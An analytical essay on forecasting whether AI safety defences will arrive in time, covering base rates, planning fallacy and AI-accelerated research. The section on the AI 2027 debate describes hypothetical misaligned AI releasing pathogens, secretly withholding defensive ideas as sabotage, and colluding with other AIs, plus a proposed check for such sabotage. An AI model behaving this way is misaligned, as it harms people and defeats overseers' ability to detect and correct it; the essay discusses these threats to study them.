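A forecaster can describe a growing threat by extending a trend, but describing a future solution in enough detail would amount to inventing it. Forecasts of famine and of the end of oil left out better farming and new ways of extracting oil because nobody had yet developed them. Bensinger makes a similar point about alignment: however many attempts have failed, somebody could still find an approach tomorrow "that just works". He would still bet heavily against it, because there are visible obstacles and many people have already tried. Both statements are reasonable,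 since the possibility of a surprise is a reason not to put the chance at zero but doesn't help a forecaster choose between 2% and 40%.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety will come from several layers of imperfect defences and a lot of work on infrastructure, both before and after companies release a model. If so, AI safety may not need a single great invention, and a forecaster who waits to imagine one will overlook the most likely kind of progress. A low probability is a warning sign of this mistake when the forecaster's only reason for it is "I can't see how anyone would do this".

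Forecasters also go wrong when they count the steps along one route to safety and forget other routes. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. With a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, he would have had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

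The low starting figure may have been reasonable. The mistake was in the probabilities for the later stages, which should have been the chances of success for a candidate who had already passed all the earlier ones. Such a candidate is stronger than he looked at the start. A candidate may also be able to avoid a stage, as Trump did when he won enough delegates to avoid the last one, a fight at the party convention. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

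Suppose interpretability will protect people only if researchers find a good method, the method works on the largest models, it withstands a model's attempts to fool it, and companies adopt it. If a forecaster gives each step a 60% chance, the chance that all four happen is 13%. But a method that has passed the early steps is probably a good one, so the later steps should get higher probabilities. With 60%, 70%, 80% and 80%, the chance is 27%. If two other lines of research also have a 27% chance each, and all three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%.

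That last step can lead to the opposite error, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Someone who lists many routes and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything look likely. If the true chance for each of the three lines is 15%, the combined chance is 39%, not 61%. The routes are also seldom independent, because one company's refusal to spend money on safety could block them all.

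Experiments suggest that people neglect what is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left out whole groups of reasons, people barely noticed, even garage mechanics. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also found that when they removed branches from a diagram, people did not move all of the missing probability to "all other" causes. A forecaster who lists four routes to safety and gives "something else" 3% should therefore suspect that the 3% is too low. But the diagrams in these experiments listed ways to fail, and someone who lists the ways attackers could beat a safeguard will also leave some out and then expect too much of the safeguard.

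### Disasters that did not happen

Forecasters who search their memories for comparable cases will recall too many failures of protection and too few successes, because failures get more public attention. For example, few people hear about a ship that turned in time to avoid sinking, since the event is recorded only in a logbook. This argument is plausible, but measuring the size of the effect would require a list of near misses.

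When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can also be unclear whether people prevented it or the threat was never serious. When one of Schubert's readers mentioned Scott Adams's list of disasters that humanity had avoided, another asked how many of them had really been coming. If Y2K would have done little damage even if nobody had fixed it, the people who predicted chaos were wrong about the threat, and their error isn't evidence of how well they forecast defence. The best evidence that people averted a disaster is that the same fault did serious damage where nobody fixed it.

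Failures can also fade from memory. People who grew up after a fishery collapsed, or after the American chestnut trees died, do not feel the loss because they never knew what came before. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so humanity's survival so far is a poor guide to how well it responds to threats of that size. A forecaster who argues that "we always muddle through" is relying on that record of survival.

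### The planning fallacy and researchers' stake in their work

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. They also asked for best-case and worst-case dates.

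| Students' estimate | Average predicted days | Average actual days | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delays were longer. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions were still informative but needed to be moved later.

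In further studies, Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud as they made predictions. People mostly imagined the steps ahead and seldom thought about earlier projects. When they explained past delays, they blamed temporary circumstances. The bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the new prediction. Working in a group seems to make the bias worse. Jarrett (2005) reports in *Is your time always running out?* that business students were even more over-optimistic about group projects.

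However, Buehler and colleagues found that people predicting how long somebody else would take made more use of that person's record and overestimated the time. An AI company may therefore set too early a date for its own safeguard, while an outside forecaster sets one that is too late. The result came from student assignments, so it is only weak evidence about research laboratories, but it does suggest caution about discounting a company's date heavily and then adding a further delay to be safe.

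Medical trials are closer to AI safety research, since nobody knows in advance whether the treatment works. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators to estimate the chance that their own new trial would meet three goals.

| Goal | Average forecast | How often it happened | Signed error | Brier score |
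|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | −16.3 points | 0.25 |
| As many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | −36.1 points | 0.38 |
| Closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | −58.8 points | 0.52 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so their answers were no better than that on the science and far worse on the schedule. Only 740 of the 4,443 investigators replied, and those who did may not be typical. Still, when a safety team says that its method will work by next summer, the date probably deserves more doubt than the claim that the method will work.

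The investigators also had a stake in success, because a successful trial helps a career, and safety researchers have the same stake in their methods. It is hard to say how much this adds to their optimism. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately understate the cost to win approval, but the students they studied had no funding to gain and were still too optimistic. A forecaster can at least check whether the person giving a date is also using it to ask for resources, and whether the date comes from a plan or from how long earlier projects took.

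### Untried defences and slow deployment

When researchers announce a defence, they have tested it only against attacks that existed before it did. Attackers then study the defence and change their methods. Suppose a new filter blocks 99% of the disguised requests its developers have collected. Somebody who finds one disguise that works can reuse it for every request and share it with others, so the filter may stop very few determined attackers until the company repairs it. The AI Security Institute's experts, who could adapt in this way, got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Forecasters should be wary of figures that a defence's inventors produced before its release.

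Even a defence that survives attack protects only the people who have it. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, admits that many of the defences he favours are feasible but unrealistic to deploy quickly in a world where much government work still runs on pen and paper. The 18-fold cut in airborne disease he describes would require deploying cleaner air (a fourfold cut), immediate alerts (threefold) and an immune boost (1.5-fold) together.

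If each measure covers only half of all transmission, clean air leaves that other half unchanged and cuts the covered half to a quarter of its previous level. Total transmission falls to 62.5%, a 1.6-fold reduction. By the same reasoning, the alerts give a 1.5-fold reduction and the immune boost a 1.2-fold reduction. If the three work independently, the combined reduction is about 2.9-fold, far less than half of the 18-fold reduction from full coverage. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others, so an 18-fold reduction would stop the disease. A 2.9-fold reduction would leave each person infecting about five others, and the disease would keep spreading.

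A forecaster who treats the date of a paper or prototype as the date the protection takes effect has probably skipped this stage.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Buterin's essay is the clearest recent argument that forecasts under-predict defence. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities in mid-2030, kills most people within hours of triggering them, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin points out that the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He adds that the defences would not have to work perfectly, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the AI from trying.

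He sets three preconditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks people can meet the last two with much more secure software and with personal AI systems that help their owners resist manipulation.

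Some of the replies disputed his forecast of defence. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, was answering a more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He doubted that people build defences before a disaster, or even after one, since governments did not respond to COVID-19 by shutting down research that makes viruses more dangerous or by investing massively in fast defences. His claim is the opposite of Schubert's, and both rest on chosen examples.

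Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson also disagreed about speed. Kokotajlo feared a six-month lag, but Davidson argued in the same thread that six months seemed fine, because an AI takeover and the building of protective infrastructure would both take years. Past rates of construction and adoption are relevant to that question, as are estimates of how much AI could speed them up. Kokotajlo agreed that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence.

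Most of the other replies were about who controls the strongest AI. Kokotajlo denied that his scenario assumes everyone else's technology stops advancing. In it, many remarkable inventions appear in 2028 and 2029, but the leading companies have by then absorbed or crushed their rivals, so misaligned AI systems do nearly all the inventing. Abram Demski similarly objected that the defences would come from AI systems allied with the attacker, and that these systems could fail to produce them or produce poor ones. He added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people can name and prepare for.

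Davidson gave a partial answer, suggesting that developers might notice if their AI systems held back good ideas for defence. Staff could ask the AI for its 50 most promising projects, ask human experts for theirs, and treat a great idea that only the humans had as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous. For comparison, he said, OpenAI could do much more today to prevent a concentration of power, but its inaction doesn't convince the public that it has bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden thought Davidson's check could have a substantial effect if the whole company took it seriously, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different. Davidson doubted that a company would make the effort.

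They also disagreed about whether several misaligned AI systems would work together. Finnveden expected them to cooperate and share the gains. Davidson thought one of them might side with humanity in return for a reward, since people can make binding promises through the law. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and Davidson conceded that people might not be competent enough to make such deals.

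Both debates include the question of whether defenders will have a trustworthy AI at all. The answer depends on alignment research, which is itself defensive progress, and on whether mergers and races leave room for a careful company. Records of vaccines or solar power help little with the part about control, because in those cases the defenders did not depend on the threat to build their defences.

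A forecaster can keep the two subjects apart with a conditional forecast. Suppose there is a 40% chance that defenders will have a capable AI they can trust. Good defences have a 50% chance of arriving in time if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. The overall chance is 23%. Now suppose Buterin is right that forecasters underrate defence, and the 50% should be 80%. The overall chance rises by 12 points, to 35%. For someone who puts the chance of a trustworthy AI at 90%, the same correction adds 27 points. Buterin and Kokotajlo could therefore agree completely about air filters but disagree about how much they matter, because they give different chances of a trustworthy AI.

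## Finding a base rate for defensive research

The 50% and 80% chances in the last example were invented. A forecaster who wants a better starting point can use a base rate, meaning the share of comparable past efforts that succeeded, and then adjust it. AI safety research has no standard base rate, so the forecaster has to decide which past efforts are comparable. That decision can easily change the answer by a factor of five or ten.

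### The reference-class problem

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used records from 2000 to 2015 to calculate how often companies' drugs get from the start of their first human trial to approval. The rate was 13.8% for all drugs, but only 3.4% for cancer drugs. The rate for cancer drugs was 11.4% when the calculation included only the main disease each drug was meant to treat. A cancer drug about to enter its first human trial may belong to all of these classes, and the records can't show which figure is its chance of approval.

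Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. People can classify the same event in different ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, although it is usually associated only with frequentism. Frequentism defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases, while subjectivism treats it as a person's degree of belief. Most forecasters think of their numbers as degrees of belief, but someone who says "30% is just how confident I am" still has to decide which past cases should affect that confidence.

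Always choosing the narrowest reference class does not solve the problem, because that class contains only the event itself, which has no record yet. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large set of predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can therefore do well without knowing any one customer's true risk, but a forecaster of AI alignment has only one field to predict.

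### The outside view

Even a rough reference class is usually better than none. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They say this "inside view" makes forecasts too optimistic because it relies on plans and scenarios. Taking the outside view means looking at what happened to similar projects.

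In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman tells how he learned this in the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox thought about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

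Fox had known about the other teams, but his written estimate was about as optimistic as everyone else's. He didn't connect their record to his forecast until Kahneman asked. Kahneman warns that the accuracy of Fox's figures was "surely a fluke" and that the episode doesn't prove the outside view works. The episode also shows why the definition of success matters. Fox's figures implied a 60% chance of a finished book, but that was the wrong base rate for a ministry that wanted schools to teach the course.

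Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and then works out where the new project belongs in that distribution. For the British government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi studied how far transport projects had gone over budget. They found that planners should add 15% to a road's estimated cost to bring the chance of overspending down to 50%, and 32% to bring it down to 20%. For railways, the figures were 40% and 57%.

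Reviewers first applied these figures in 2004, to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the railway figures, the reviewers calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance. The example shows how the method changes a forecast, but not whether the new forecast was more accurate.

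*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favourable results, with exceptions. In one comparison, the method beat others only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A study of 52 projects found that matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left in the class. Most of the evidence comes from construction, and an earlier review found no statistically validated research on the method outside engineering.

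Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Both warnings apply to aligning systems much more capable than people.

### How to calculate a base rate

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance that a new technique for detecting hidden aims in AI models will prove useful. The steps are the same for any class, and the numbers here are invented:

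1. Define success. It could mean a published result, or it could mean that an AI company uses the technique and outside experts have failed to defeat it. The forecaster chooses the second definition.
2. Fix the starting point. Techniques that have already worked on a large model will succeed more often than ideas on a whiteboard. The forecaster starts counting at the first published result.
3. Count every attempt, including those that people abandoned. The forecaster searches old conference programmes and lists of grants, and finds 60 techniques, six of which succeeded. If she had counted only the 15 that people still discuss, the success rate would have seemed to be 40%.
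4. Set a time limit. She chooses five years. But 24 of the 60 techniques are less than five years old, and none of these has succeeded yet. Counting them as failures would give a rate of 10%, so she leaves them out.
5. Estimate the rate. Six successes out of 36 is 17%.
6. Repeat the process with several other classes. If they give 5%, 17% and 30%, that range is a better guide to her uncertainty than any one of the figures.

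Leaving out the recent techniques wastes information. A common alternative is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. For each year, it divides the number of successes by the number of techniques still unsuccessful and under observation. A two-year-old technique counts in the first two years and then drops out. Multiplying the yearly chances of not succeeding gives the share that would still be unsuccessful after five years.

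### Why two vaccine studies disagree

Wong and colleagues found that 33.4% of infectious disease vaccines that entered human trials won approval. Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, put the chance of reaching the market at 6%, with an average development time of 10.7 years. "The success rate for vaccines" therefore varies more than fivefold depending on which figure is quoted.

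The main reason is that they start at different points. Wong and colleagues start with the first human trial, whereas Pronker and colleagues start with preclinical work, in laboratories and on animals. Most candidates fail before anyone tries them on people, so those that reach a human trial are already a select group. Pronker and colleagues also give figures for later stages, and these make sense only as chances of reaching the market from each stage:

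| Starting point | Pronker and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 6–7% | Not studied |
| Phase 1, the first human trials | 17% | 33.4% |
| Phase 2 | 21% | 42.1% |
| Phase 3, the largest trials | 67% | 85.4% |

Pronker and colleagues' own figure rises to 17% when counted from the start of human trials instead of from preclinical work. That explains about half the gap in proportional terms, but Wong and colleagues' figure is still twice as high.

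The rest must come from differences in the data and the way the researchers counted. Wong and colleagues left out programmes still in progress. If their database recorded Phases 1 and 3 for a drug but not Phase 2, they assumed that the drug had passed Phase 2. This method gave the 13.8% success rate for all drugs. An older method, which multiplies the success rates observed at each phase, gave 6.9% from the same data. Pronker and colleagues excluded vaccines already on the market, which probably lowered their success rate. The studies also covered different years and may have included a different mix of diseases.

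The definition of success can also vary within a study. Pronker and colleagues give HIV vaccines a 2% success rate from preclinical work, although none had been approved. The 2% is the chance of getting to the most advanced stage that any HIV vaccine had reached, not the chance of producing a working vaccine.

The preclinical figure is the more natural comparison for a new alignment method, because researchers have usually tried it only on small models or under simple conditions. For example, the deception probes that the AI Security Institute tested worked well on small models but less well on a larger one. A misuse filter that has already held up for hours against skilled attackers is more like a vaccine in Phase 2 or 3.

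### Other classes and what they lack

Open problems in mathematics resemble alignment because nobody knows in advance what a solution will look like, or whether there is one. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for evidence about the future of AI, examined conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The time taken to solve them closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. On this curve, the chance of a solution in the coming year is the same however long the problem has been open. The chance over ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/100), or about 7%.

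This figure covers only conjectures that people remember. As AI Impacts points out, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make solutions look faster than they are. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make solutions look slower. One way to avoid both problems is to list open problems first and then wait to see which are solved. Sempere (2023) took a list of unsolved conjectures from Wikipedia, and the accompanying dataset, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), gives the chance that somebody will solve them by 2027 and by 2032.

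The half-life also predates AI systems that can solve open problems, a change that Quanta Magazine (2026) describes for the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 of 1,221 Erdős problems as resolved in September 2026. This count does not give a rate, because it doesn't account for how long each problem was open. It also includes disproved conjectures. A disproof settles a question in mathematics, but a proof that an alignment method cannot work would not protect anyone.

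Forecasters more interested in sudden breakthroughs can use AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which examined 38 technological trends for single advances worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found clear cases in 12 of them, or 32%. But many of the trends covered centuries, and the average rate was only about 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance over ten years. Even this may be too high for a typical technology, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

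The base rate also depends on what is counted as one technology. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the investigators checked someone else's list of possible jumps against the project's results. Three of the seven strongest candidates that the project had studied were real, which suggested that 32% was too low. But some entries on the list were as broad as "robotics", and a category with many technologies has many chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

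Most of the trends in the investigation concern capabilities, such as the speed of travel or the power of explosives. The effect of penicillin on syphilis is an exception. American cases fell steeply after 1941, but neither cases nor deaths showed a jump of even ten years. A defence can therefore do a great deal of good without a sudden break in the trend. On average, large jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in the trends. A base rate for jumps can help forecast sudden progress, but it would badly understate the chance of useful progress.

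Like alignment research, long engineering programmes need many people to work together for years, often to an optimistic schedule. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average delays of 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric projects. But engineers know how to build a dam before they start, whereas nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system. The distributions that Flyvbjerg used also include only completed projects, so they can't be used to estimate how many projects never finish. This makes the class better for adjusting a date than for estimating the chance of success. If a safety team expects its work to take four years, a 45% delay would extend that to 5.8 years, provided the method works at all.

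Relying too much on a discouraging base rate can also mean rejecting good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference class forecasting prevented some bad projects but also led to the rejection of some good ones. A funder of safety research who rejected every programme with a low chance of success would have the same problem, and it could be worse if one success was valuable enough to make up for many failures.

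The closest reference class for AI defence is published machine-learning defences that other researchers later attacked. Two of nine defences for image classifiers survived when Anish Athalye and colleagues re-tested them in 2018, and none of 13 survived a similar exercise by Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. These defences were not a fair sample. Researchers tend to re-test defences they expect to fail, because a successful attack is more interesting to publish. Suppose 40 of 100 published defences are sound, and experts can usually recognise them. If the experts attack only the defences that look weak, almost none of those will survive, even though the survival rate across all 100 would be 40%.

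| Class | Rate | What it shares with alignment | What it lacks | Agreed test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, from preclinical work | 6% reach the market, after about 11 years | Many early ideas fail in later tests | An intelligent adversary | Trials and a regulator's approval |
| Famous conjectures | 7% solved in ten years | No known route to a solution | The need to work on real systems | A valid proof or disproof |
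| Large technological jumps | At most about 1% in ten years | Possible breakthroughs | A focus on protection | A break in a measured trend |
| Long engineering programmes | Delays of 45–74% for dams and hydropower | Years of coordinated work | Doubt about whether the method can work | A finished, working project |
| Re-tested defences | Very few survive | Adversaries who adapt | A fair sample, and threats as capable as future AI | Whether expert attacks succeed |

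Each of these classes has a fairly clear test of success, but alignment does not, because nobody can safely test a method on a superintelligent system. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about how many of the same ten alignment programmes had succeeded. One might count a method that made today's models more honest, while the other might insist on evidence that it would work on much more capable ones. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by estimating the chance of a narrower result, such as a model withstanding 100 hours of expert attempts to make it misbehave. The forecaster then has to estimate separately how likely that result is to protect people from later systems.

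### What ten failures can establish

Suppose a strict judge decides that none of ten alignment programmes has succeeded. The observed success rate is 0%, but ten failures do not make it certain that the next programme will fail. A standard correction is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. With no successes in ten attempts, that is 1/12, or 8.3%.

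The rule follows from assuming that, before anyone has tried, every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Each possible rate is then weighted by how well it fits the record, and the rule gives the weighted average. This equals the success rate you would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Ten failures say very little about the true success rate:

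| True success rate | Chance of ten failures in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |

Ten straight failures would be unsurprising if the true success rate were 1%, 5% or 10%, and only somewhat surprising if it were 20%. Under Laplace's assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 24%, which is still a wide range.

The estimate of 8.3% also depends heavily on the starting assumption. With no record, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for most difficult research. Someone who had studied other fields might instead start at 3%, held as firmly as if she had seen one success in 33 attempts. After the same ten failures, her estimate would be one in 43, or 2.3%, which is less than a third of the estimate from Laplace's rule.

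A forecaster can also apply Laplace's rule to years instead of attempts. If a problem has been open for *n* years, the chance that somebody solves it in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Someone who thinks that serious work on alignment began ten years ago gets a 48% chance of a solution in the next ten years. Someone who dates it to 25 years ago gets 28%. The half-life for famous conjectures gives 7%. Laplace's rule doesn't account for how hard the problem is or how many people are working on it, so forecasters should use it only when they have no better reference class.

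### From one programme to a whole field

A field may need only one of its programmes to succeed, in which case its chance of success can be high even if each programme's chance is low. If each of *n* independent programmes has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 40 programmes at 3% each, that is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%.

The calculation assumes that the programmes are independent. Programmes in the same field often share assumptions, and if one assumption is wrong, many programmes will fail together. For example, every method that monitors a model's written reasoning depends on the important reasoning appearing in the text. If the 40 programmes are equivalent to eight independent ones, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.97^8, or 22%.

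HIV vaccines show how large this mistake can be. About 13% of the 605 vaccine candidates in Pronker and colleagues' data, or 78, were for HIV. If each had an independent 6% chance of reaching the market, there was a 99% chance that at least one would succeed. None had been approved when the study appeared, and none has been since. The candidates all faced the same unusually difficult virus, so their chances of success were not independent. The general rate for vaccines was also too high for HIV, but a lower rate would not have fixed the estimate by itself. Even at 2% each, 78 independent candidates would have had a 79% chance of producing at least one vaccine.

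COVID-19 vaccines show how a field can spread its risks. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* (Ng, Liu and Mahalingam, 2020) listed more than 100 candidates, 19 of them in human trials by July 2020, and sorted them into eight known types of technology, such as RNA vaccines and vaccines made from inactivated virus. A problem with one type would not necessarily have affected the others. But the types were not fully independent, because many candidates targeted the same part of the virus, its spike protein.

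Ng and colleagues expected that DNA and RNA vaccines would almost certainly take much longer to get through regulation than conventional ones, because regulators had never approved one for people. But the first Covid-19 vaccine Britain approved was an RNA vaccine. If experts can be this wrong about which approach will be fastest, a field may improve its chances more by adding a new approach than by adding another programme to the favourite one.

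A forecaster can estimate how many independent chances a field has by grouping programmes that would fail for the same reason. If 40 programmes form eight groups of five, and the programmes in each group would succeed or fail together, the field has eight independent chances. In practice, programmes in the same group can also fail for reasons of their own.

It may seem that the number of independent programmes matters no more than the success rate. When *p* is small, the formula depends mostly on *n* × *p*, so dividing either number by five has about the same effect. But a shared assumption can also put a ceiling on the chance of success, and beyond that point a higher success rate hardly helps. Suppose that all 40 programmes depend on one assumption, which has a 25% chance of being true. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has an independent 12% chance of success, so the overall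 chance for each programme is still 3%. The last column of this table shows the result:

| Chance for each programme | 40 independent programmes | Equivalent of 8 independent programmes | 40 programmes with one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 45% | 11% | 23% |
| 3% | 70% | 22% | 25% |
| 6% | 92% | 39% | 25% |

If the programmes all depend on the same assumption, quadrupling their success rate from 1.5% to 6% raises the field's chance of success by only two percentage points. Adding hundreds more such programmes would not raise it above 25%. But one programme that did not depend on the assumption, with an independent 3% chance of success, would raise it from about 25% to 27%, as much as quadrupling the success rate did.

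Uncertainty about the reference class has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is like a very hard field, in which 1% of programmes succeed, and a 10% chance that it is like an easier one, in which 21% do. The average is 3%. But if she puts 3% into the formula for 40 programmes, she gets a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, which is too high. She should calculate that chance separately for each case. It is 33% in the hard field and almost 100% in the easier one, so the weighted average is 40%. She has to separate the cases because the programmes all belong to the same field, even if they have nothing else in common, so if she has chosen the wrong class for one, she has probably chosen the wrong class for all of them.

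## Adjusting the base rate for effort, AI assistance and rising threats

The records of vaccines, conjectures and dams all come from people working at human speed. A forecaster who uses one of these base rates for AI safety has to adjust it, because the field is growing and AI systems now do part of the research. The same systems also help companies build more dangerous ones, so the forecaster has to estimate both how soon a defence will arrive and whether it will arrive before the threat.

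### How effort changes a hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant at λ per year, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Suppose a forecaster gives some defensive advance a hazard rate of 5% a year for the whole field, which already accounts for how many programmes are trying and how much they depend on one another. The chance of success within five years is then 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%.

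To adjust for effort, the forecaster multiplies λ by some factor. If the success rate is proportional to effort, doubling effort doubles the rate to 10%. If it is proportional to the square root of effort, doubling effort raises the rate to only about 7.1%.

| Research effort | Chance within five years, if success scales with effort | If it scales with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22% | 22% |
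| Doubled | 39% | 30% |
| Four times as much | 63% | 39% |
| Ten times as much | 92% | 55% |

The choice of rule makes a modest difference after one doubling but a very large one after a tenfold increase, the size of increase people now discuss for AI assistance.

Twice as many researchers could get through a long list of separate experiments twice as fast, but the gain will be smaller if they duplicate each other's work, if the field has already tried its best ideas, or if everyone is waiting for the same computers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Doubling the staff alone multiplies output by 1.4, while doubling both staff and computing power doubles it. Whether a forecaster should assume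 that output grows in proportion to staff or with its square root therefore depends partly on whether a safety team's computing budget grows with its staff, which the forecaster can check. OpenAI's superalignment team sometimes struggled to get computing power, which suggests that its output would have grown with the square root of its staff at best.

A more direct test would compare the field's success rate before and after it doubled in size, but this needs many successes. Distinguishing a doubling of the rate from a 1.4-fold rise by two standard errors would take roughly 50 successes before the growth and 90 after it. Alignment has no agreed test of success, so a researcher would have to count narrower milestones by a fixed standard. They would also have to separate the effect of more people from that of better AI tools, since both arrived in the same years.

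Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical problems. A base rate that fitted the field in 2022 would therefore need to rise by a factor of between 1.4 and two. Spending is harder to count than people because much of it happens inside AI companies, which rarely publish how much money or computing power their safety teams get.

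Even an accurate headcount may soon be a poor measure of research effort. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now manages AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of 2026.

### How much AI speeds up research

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to its internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed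 that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

That estimate rests largely on an index that merges many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index includes unreleased Anthropic models, so outsiders looking only at public models could easily have missed the change. METR warned that the acceleration might be overstated, because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

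Anthropic employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because one person's saved time does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

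Cotra thinks that a figure near ten is nevertheless about right for labour, and that it fits METR's twofold estimate. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument goes like this:

1. Better models come from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times.
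2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. Under the square-root rule, improving them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much by now.

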